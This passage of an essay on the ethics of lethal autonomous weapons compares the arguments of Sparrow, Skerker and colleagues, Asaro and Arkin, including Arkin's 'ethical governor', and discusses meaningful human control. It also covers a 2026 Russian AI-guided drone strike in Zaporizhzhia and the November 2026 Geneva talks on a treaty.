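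Skerker and colleagues find this unconvincing. They say that poison gas, napalm and starvation are evil because they are cruel to their victims, and that autonomous weapons need not be cruel. But Sparrow had already questioned whether cruelty explains why some methods of war are evil, and his example of corpses shows that an act of war can be wrong without hurting anyone.

Sparrow's reliance on convention is a more serious weakness. If public revulsion is what makes the weapons disrespectful, they could become respectful once people got used to them. Some of the revulsion may also come from a belief that the machines would run amok, but Sparrow's argument assumes they wouldn't. Skerker and colleagues are right that surveys of public revulsion need scrutiny before anyone treats them as decisive.

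They also suggest in a footnote that Sparrow may have misread Nagel. As they understand him, Nagel was concerned with the person under attack. An attacker respects an enemy by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, and disrespects him by targeting him for his ethnicity or for being in the wrong place. Nagel must have assumed in 1972 that a human would do the aiming, but a sophisticated machine could draw the same distinction.

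This reading captures part of Nagel's view, but Nagel also wanted the attack to manifest an attitude. Someone must have that attitude, and Sparrow is entitled to ask who. Skerker and colleagues can hardly dismiss the question, since their own argument depends on what the attacker can understand.

### Whether the martial contract supports Sparrow

Skerker and colleagues believe that Sparrow noticed a real wrong but didn't find its source. They say the source is that soldiers cede their right not to be attacked only to duty-bearers. If nobody is accountable for a soldier's death, then whatever killed him was not a duty-bearer, and the killing violated a right he had never ceded to it. This is why they think a responsibility gap matters even when the weapon makes no mistakes.

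Skerker and colleagues explain the disrespect in a similar way. They argue that an officer who sends an autonomous weapon fails to treat his enemies as moral equals, because the weapon has no permission to attack them. Sparrow's critics can say that an accurate weapon respects enemy soldiers because it reliably stops attacking them once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. But on Skerker and colleagues' argument, all of the weapon's targets are illegitimate, however accurately it selects them.

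To make this argument, Purves and Jenkins had to treat machine understanding as important, which they had earlier denied. In 2016 they wrote that the computer programs AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Watson, which won a television quiz, had made worries about machine "understanding" moot, because machines could outperform people with or without it. By 2020 their objection depended on a machine's inability to understand the value of a life. The two positions are compatible, because the first is about how well a machine performs and the second is about whether it may kill. But better performance, their main answer to Sparrow, does not answer their own 2020 objection.

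Their explanation of the responsibility gap oddly implies that somebody is to blame, which Sparrow denied, because on their account the commander wrongs enemy soldiers by sending the machine. One could say that the commander is responsible for sending the machine but not for its selection of this particular victim. Even so, the victim's family would have someone to accuse, so much of the complaint Sparrow made on their behalf would no longer apply.

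Skerker and colleagues' account of disrespect is closer to Sparrow's, but it also changes the objection. Sparrow thinks the disrespect is itself the wrong, while they think it consists in ignoring the terms on which soldiers may kill each other, which assume that combatants are moral equals. If McMahan is right that an unjust invader loses his right not to be attacked, a machine that kills him violates no right of his. Sparrow could still object, because people can owe respect even to someone they are entitled to kill. For example, a state that thinks it may execute a murderer still must not put his body on display.

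The 2020 argument therefore replaces Sparrow's objections more than it supports them. It has the advantage of not relying on public opinion, and it identifies exactly which of an enemy soldier's rights the commander violated. But a reader who rejects the moral equality of combatants cannot accept it, though they can still accept Sparrow's objections.

### Asaro on human judgment

Peter Asaro, who teaches at The New School in New York, co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In a 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, he argued that existing law supports a ban. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to weigh civilian deaths against military gain, and to use force only when necessary. Asaro thinks these rules, like the human rights to life and due process, presuppose a human being who interprets them. He argues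 that no state may let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged that force legitimate in the particular case.

Due process is the right to fair legal treatment before the state takes away someone's life or liberty. In a passage that Skerker and colleagues quote, Asaro describes it as the right to challenge the rules themselves and ask whether they suit the case at hand. It includes a right to appeal to human understanding. Suppose an army treats anyone who carries a rifle near a certain road at night as hostile. A soldier who sees an armed shepherd guarding his flock there can decide that the rule wasn't meant for him, but a machine that only applied the rule would shoot him.

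A better machine might learn to spare shepherds, but Asaro's argument can still hold if it concerns authority and not just skill. Even if a computer always reached the correct verdict, a defendant with a right to a human judge would have lost something, because no human would have heard his case. Understood this way, Asaro's argument is as deontological as Skerker's.

But courts and battlefields are very different. A soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy, who has no chance to question the rule or appeal to anyone. The attacker's duty to ask whether the rule fits the case does carry over from the courtroom. This duty most helps people whose status is in doubt, such as the shepherd or a man trying to surrender. It does little for an enemy who is plainly a legitimate target, since any competent judge would have decided against him.

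Skerker and colleagues care most about the enemy soldier. They start from what soldiers on opposite sides owe each other, and they think a machine wrongs a soldier even when he is clearly a lawful target. Asaro starts from rights that everyone has, in peace as well as in war, so his argument applies just as directly to civilians and would also cover an armed police robot.

Skerker and colleagues extend their argument to civilians, but on a narrower basis. They reason that civilians want an army to fight for them, know that it will sometimes kill foreign civilians, and so must accept the same risk from the other side. This reasoning doesn't obviously apply to an aid worker from a neutral country, who has no army in the war, though Asaro's argument easily does. If she has ceded nothing, human soldiers also wrong her when they kill her by accident, so Skerker and colleagues' argument gives her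 no special complaint against machines.

Asaro wants states to adopt a treaty that codifies the duty not to delegate killing, whereas Skerker and colleagues stop short of calling for a ban.

### Where Sparrow and Asaro stand on a ban

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary groups Asaro with Sparrow because both support at least a temporary ban and appeal to the humanity of the person under attack. Asaro still supported a ban eight years after his article. Carnegie Council's podcast episode *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) gives "Ban them" as his solution to the spread of these weapons.

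Sparrow conceded in 2016 that his appeal to convention made the case against autonomous weapons weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but he thought it was strong enough to justify a treaty. He has since returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, an essay whose subtitle refers to whole military operations rather than only weapons.

*The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, Jacobin's September 2026 interview with Sparrow, notes that he has called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In it he said that "unless people band together to stop it, this is the future of war". He finds some of these weapons more disturbing than others. He said it is hard to worry much about a mine that can tell a tractor from an armored vehicle, but easier to see something wrong when people imagine an AI system like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets. He doubted that the Russian drone reported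 to have killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer was fully autonomous, because people had chosen what kind of object it would attack and which gas station to send it towards.

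## Arkin's ethical robots, and proposals for a ban or for human control

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that autonomous weapons may one day behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. They would still make mistakes, but he thinks they could make fewer than soldiers and so kill fewer civilians. He therefore opposes an immediate ban, though he too wants states to hold off on using the weapons for now.

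### Why machines might behave better than soldiers

Arkin doesn't claim that a robot could be a moral agent. In one essay he notes that he doesn't use "autonomy" in the philosopher's sense of free will. Arkin (2014) leaves open how well robots will obey the laws of war, but thinks they could do so without a human being's full moral faculties. As *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* sums up his position, he asks that a machine do better than the average soldier.

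Arkin's main evidence about the average soldier is a 2006 survey in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. More than 1,700 soldiers and Marines answered anonymously. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought troops should treat them all as insurgents. Only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

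These answers are disturbing, but they mostly concern attitudes and lesser abuses. They don't show how often soldiers kill civilians unlawfully, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. They also describe faults a robot wouldn't have, such as kicking a prisoner out of anger. A robot may instead shoot a man because his shovel looks like a rifle, and no survey of soldiers can measure how often that would happen.

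Arkin has a better argument that doesn't depend on the survey. Soldiers at a checkpoint sometimes fire on a family whose car fails to stop, because they could be killed while waiting to find out who is inside. An army can accept losing a robot, so the robot can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. But a remotely controlled robot has the same advantage, since its operator is somewhere safe. To make this an argument for autonomy, Arkin has to add that enemies can jam the radio link, or that distant operators still get tired and angry.

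### How Arkin's software would check an attack

Arkin's design centers on a program he calls an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. In outline, it works like this:

1. The robot's control software identifies a possible target and proposes to attack it.
2. The governor compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war, such as the rule against attacking hospitals. A single violation blocks the attack.
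3. The governor then checks whether the robot's orders and rules of engagement actually require it to attack this kind of target. If they don't, it holds its fire.
4. If they do, the program estimates how many civilians the attack would harm and compares this with the military importance of the target. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for the least harmful combination, and if even that would do too much harm, the robot doesn't fire.

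Arkin and his colleagues tested the program in a simulation based on a real event. In 2006 an American drone over Afghanistan filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at what appeared to be a funeral, and US forces did not fire because the men were in a cemetery. In the simulation, the governor also blocked an attack on fighters in a cemetery.

In Arkin's design, if an attack harms more civilians than the program predicted, the robot loses the use of some of its weapons for the rest of the mission, an effect he modeled on guilt. The operator also has to accept responsibility before the mission for what the robot may do. Sparrow would doubt that a person can fairly take on responsibility for choices he can't foresee, but the design at least ensures that the army can tell victims' families who accepted it.

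The simulated cemetery was easy because the program already had it on its map. A rule against shooting people who are surrendering is just as easy to write, but a robot can apply it only if it can recognize surrender in smoke, at night, or in a man too badly hurt to raise his hands. Machine vision has improved enormously since Arkin designed the governor, so this problem is smaller than it was. The last step is difficult because somebody must decide in advance how many civilian deaths each kind of target is worth, without seeing the place where the robot will use that number. Asaro's objection that no person has judged the particular case applies directly to this step.

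The governor also protects civilians only if the army using it wants to protect them. A government that planned a massacre could delete the prohibitions and its robots would obey, whereas some human soldiers might refuse.

Arkin's position on a ban follows from his reliance on evidence. He favors a moratorium until states agree on what they would be regulating and researchers find out whether the machines can reduce civilian deaths. He has said he is not averse to a ban if they can't. In practice, he agrees with Sparrow and Asaro that armies shouldn't use these weapons yet, but he disagrees with them about what should happen if the machines do reduce civilian deaths.

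### Ten deaths or four

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins could accept almost everything Arkin says about machines, including that they may make fewer mistakes than soldiers. But they disagree with him about whether good conduct is enough to make killing by machines permissible.

In a hypothetical case, an army with a just cause has to take a town defended by sixty enemy soldiers. Human troops would kill all sixty and wrongly kill ten civilians, while autonomous weapons would kill the same sixty and wrongly kill four civilians.

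Arkin would send the machines, because that saves six people. His standard doesn't settle how sure the army must be of the numbers. It also compares machines with soldiers in only a single attack. If commanders who no longer risked their own troops attacked three towns instead of one, the machines would kill twelve civilians, two more than the soldiers would have killed in one town.

Sparrow would object to sending the machines. He would ask who will answer for the four civilians, and say that the army treats the sixty soldiers with contempt by having machines hunt them. But he calls it a moral tragedy to use an evil weapon that saves lives, which suggests that he sees the six deaths as a serious reason to send the machines. He does not say how many deaths would outweigh his objection.

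Asaro would also refuse, because nobody has judged the force legitimate in each case. He would probably question the choice itself, since he wants researchers to use technology to help people make better decisions. If troops with better sensors, and software that warned them of nearby civilians, would wrongly kill five people, using the machines instead would save only one life. Arkin also welcomes systems that advise soldiers, so both men could support this solution. It doesn't settle what Asaro would tell the six civilians' families if no such technology were available.

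On Skerker and colleagues' account, the sixty enemy soldiers matter most, because the machines would wrong them and human troops who fought by the rules would not. The troops' attack would therefore wrong ten people, while a commander who sent the machines would wrong sixty-four. They do not conclude that he must send the troops, because they take no position on whether their objection to the machines outweighs the lives saved.

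Suppose a commander can use either machines or human soldiers to kill sixty enemy soldiers, and six more civilians will die if he uses humans. Skerker and colleagues object that the machines would kill without permission, but it is hard to see how serious a wrong they could take this to be. If it is a slight wrong, six civilian lives easily outweigh it, and the objection will rarely change what a commander should do. If it is a grave wrong, comparable to murder, then sixty such wrongs should outweigh six lives, and the commander must let the six civilians die so that humans rather than machines kill the soldiers. Few people would accept that. Skerker and colleagues' theory seems to favor the second answer, since it explains the permission to kill in war by the right that soldiers cede. They could say that violating a right counts for less when its owner would have died anyway, but they would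 need an argument for this.

### What the campaign wants

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of advocacy groups, once sought a ban on all autonomous weapons but now wants a treaty that bans some and regulates the rest. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and any that their users cannot meaningfully control. States could keep others, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, if they limited what the weapons could attack, where, and for how long. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a similar combination since 2021.

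The requirement of meaningful human control comes from the British advocacy group Article 36, which introduced the phrase in 2013. It requires that the person using a weapon understand how it works, what it will treat as a target, and what is in the area where it will operate. She must also limit where and for how long it operates, so that her information stays accurate. An officer can have a good idea of what a weapon will hit if she switches it on for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but not if she leaves it on for a week over a city. Someone must also be able to intervene in time and be accountable for the result.

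A human in the loop does not necessarily have this kind of control. An operator who approves a computer's targets every few seconds, with no time to check them, controls very little. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have therefore proposed that a weapon is under meaningful human control if its behavior responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people in charge, and if at least one person involved in designing or using it understands what it can do and her responsibility for it. On their account, even a weapon that acts without supervision could meet these conditions.

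The 2020 argument supports part of the campaign's program. If soldiers cannot cede to a machine their right not to be targeted, a ban on weapons that target people protects that right. The argument gives less support to a ban on weapons aimed at equipment, because a radar station has no rights. Tanks are a harder case, because a machine that selects a tank usually kills its crew. Skerker and colleagues don't discuss whether the machine thereby targets the crew, but they would probably object, as they do when a machine kills civilians by accident.

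Skerker and colleagues differ from the campaign about simple weapons. A sentry gun that fired at anything warm would be among the first weapons the campaign would forbid, since it targets people and can't tell a soldier from a child. Skerker and colleagues regard a weapon this crude as a mere tool, and object only to the sophisticated machine that Arkin hopes to build. A ban on targeting people would cover both weapons, but the 2020 argument justifies banning only the sophisticated one, so the case for banning the sentry gun has to rest on ordinary concern for civilians.

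Skerker and colleagues leave open how much target selection a machine must do before its commander no longer counts as the one targeting. The idea of human control could also help them here, since they could say that a commander still does the targeting as long as he has meaningful control over the attack. But then a commander with enough control could use a sophisticated weapon without wronging anyone, and their objection would become an argument for regulation. Arkin could accept much of that, but not the ban on targeting people, which would forbid his robots even if they proved far safer than soldiers.

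### Who targeted the gas station?

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a nineteen-year-old student and two men. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, operators had directed the drone to the station, where its software was to choose the final target on its own. Its makers had trained it to recognize propane tanks, but the drone never reached them because it failed to get around a nearby building.

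The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the story but also had wreckage to examine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the six or so in the group was sending radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in drones of this type, with images of the terrain and code that showed what the software would attack. The reporters photographed two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

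Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Sparrow, who doubts that the drone was fully autonomous, pointed out to Jacobin that the Israeli Harpy, an older weapon, already circles an area until someone switches on an air-defense radar, then crashes into the radar.

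He is right that people did most of the targeting, since the drone only had to pick out a tank when it arrived. On Skerker and colleagues' account, the drone looks like a crude homing weapon and therefore only a tool, so the operator himself attacked the station.

The case is also a poor test of their objection for other reasons. The three people who died were civilians, and nobody targeted them. If the attack on the station was unlawful, the operator wronged them, and he would also have wronged them by using an ordinary guided missile.

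The campaign's proposals fit the case better. A ban on weapons that target people wouldn't cover a drone that looks for propane tanks, but the rules for other autonomous weapons would. An operator who sends a drone to a city gas station can expect civilians to be there, and he can't call it off when they appear because it has no antenna. Arkin's governor would have to estimate the harm to those civilians before the attack, and a cheap drone that can't steer around a building is unlikely to do that well. His hopes depend on armies paying for machines that can limit harm to civilians, but the computer in these drones costs a few hundred dollars.

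Ukraine is also testing weapons that select their own targets, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza reports that before this summer the two armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen.

### The Geneva conference

The campaign had hoped that states would agree to negotiate a treaty when they met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention covers especially harmful weapons and banned blinding lasers in 1995. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the conference ended on November 21 with an agreement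 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules.

Many states supported a treaty. Midway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 of them in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, puts the number at more than 100.

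The opposition came mainly from Russia and the United States. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. In *Killer robots*, a report for NPR, Foulkes (2026) writes that the United States then proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines. She adds that Israel had also signaled reluctance to accept binding rules.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the cuts to the text. He writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches the news reports. Earlier in the week a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions,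 and both were gone an hour and a half later.

States have until 2028 to decide whether the instrument will be binding, and whether it will forbid any weapons or, as some drafts suggested, mostly restate existing law. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for a treaty.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, told Foulkes that there is a moral objection to letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies, and "that's not something that you can fix with better technology". This is a deontological objection to Arkin's whole approach. But Hinds also said that the commander remains accountable for an unlawful attack. That is closer to the view of Skerker and colleagues than to that of Sparrow, who thought it would be unfair to blame the commander.

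The talks will still run by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text again in 2028. Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to make one elsewhere. A group of willing states did this with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, after the same convention had failed to produce a ban. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined that treaty, and several of Russia's neighbors have left it since Russia invaded Ukraine.
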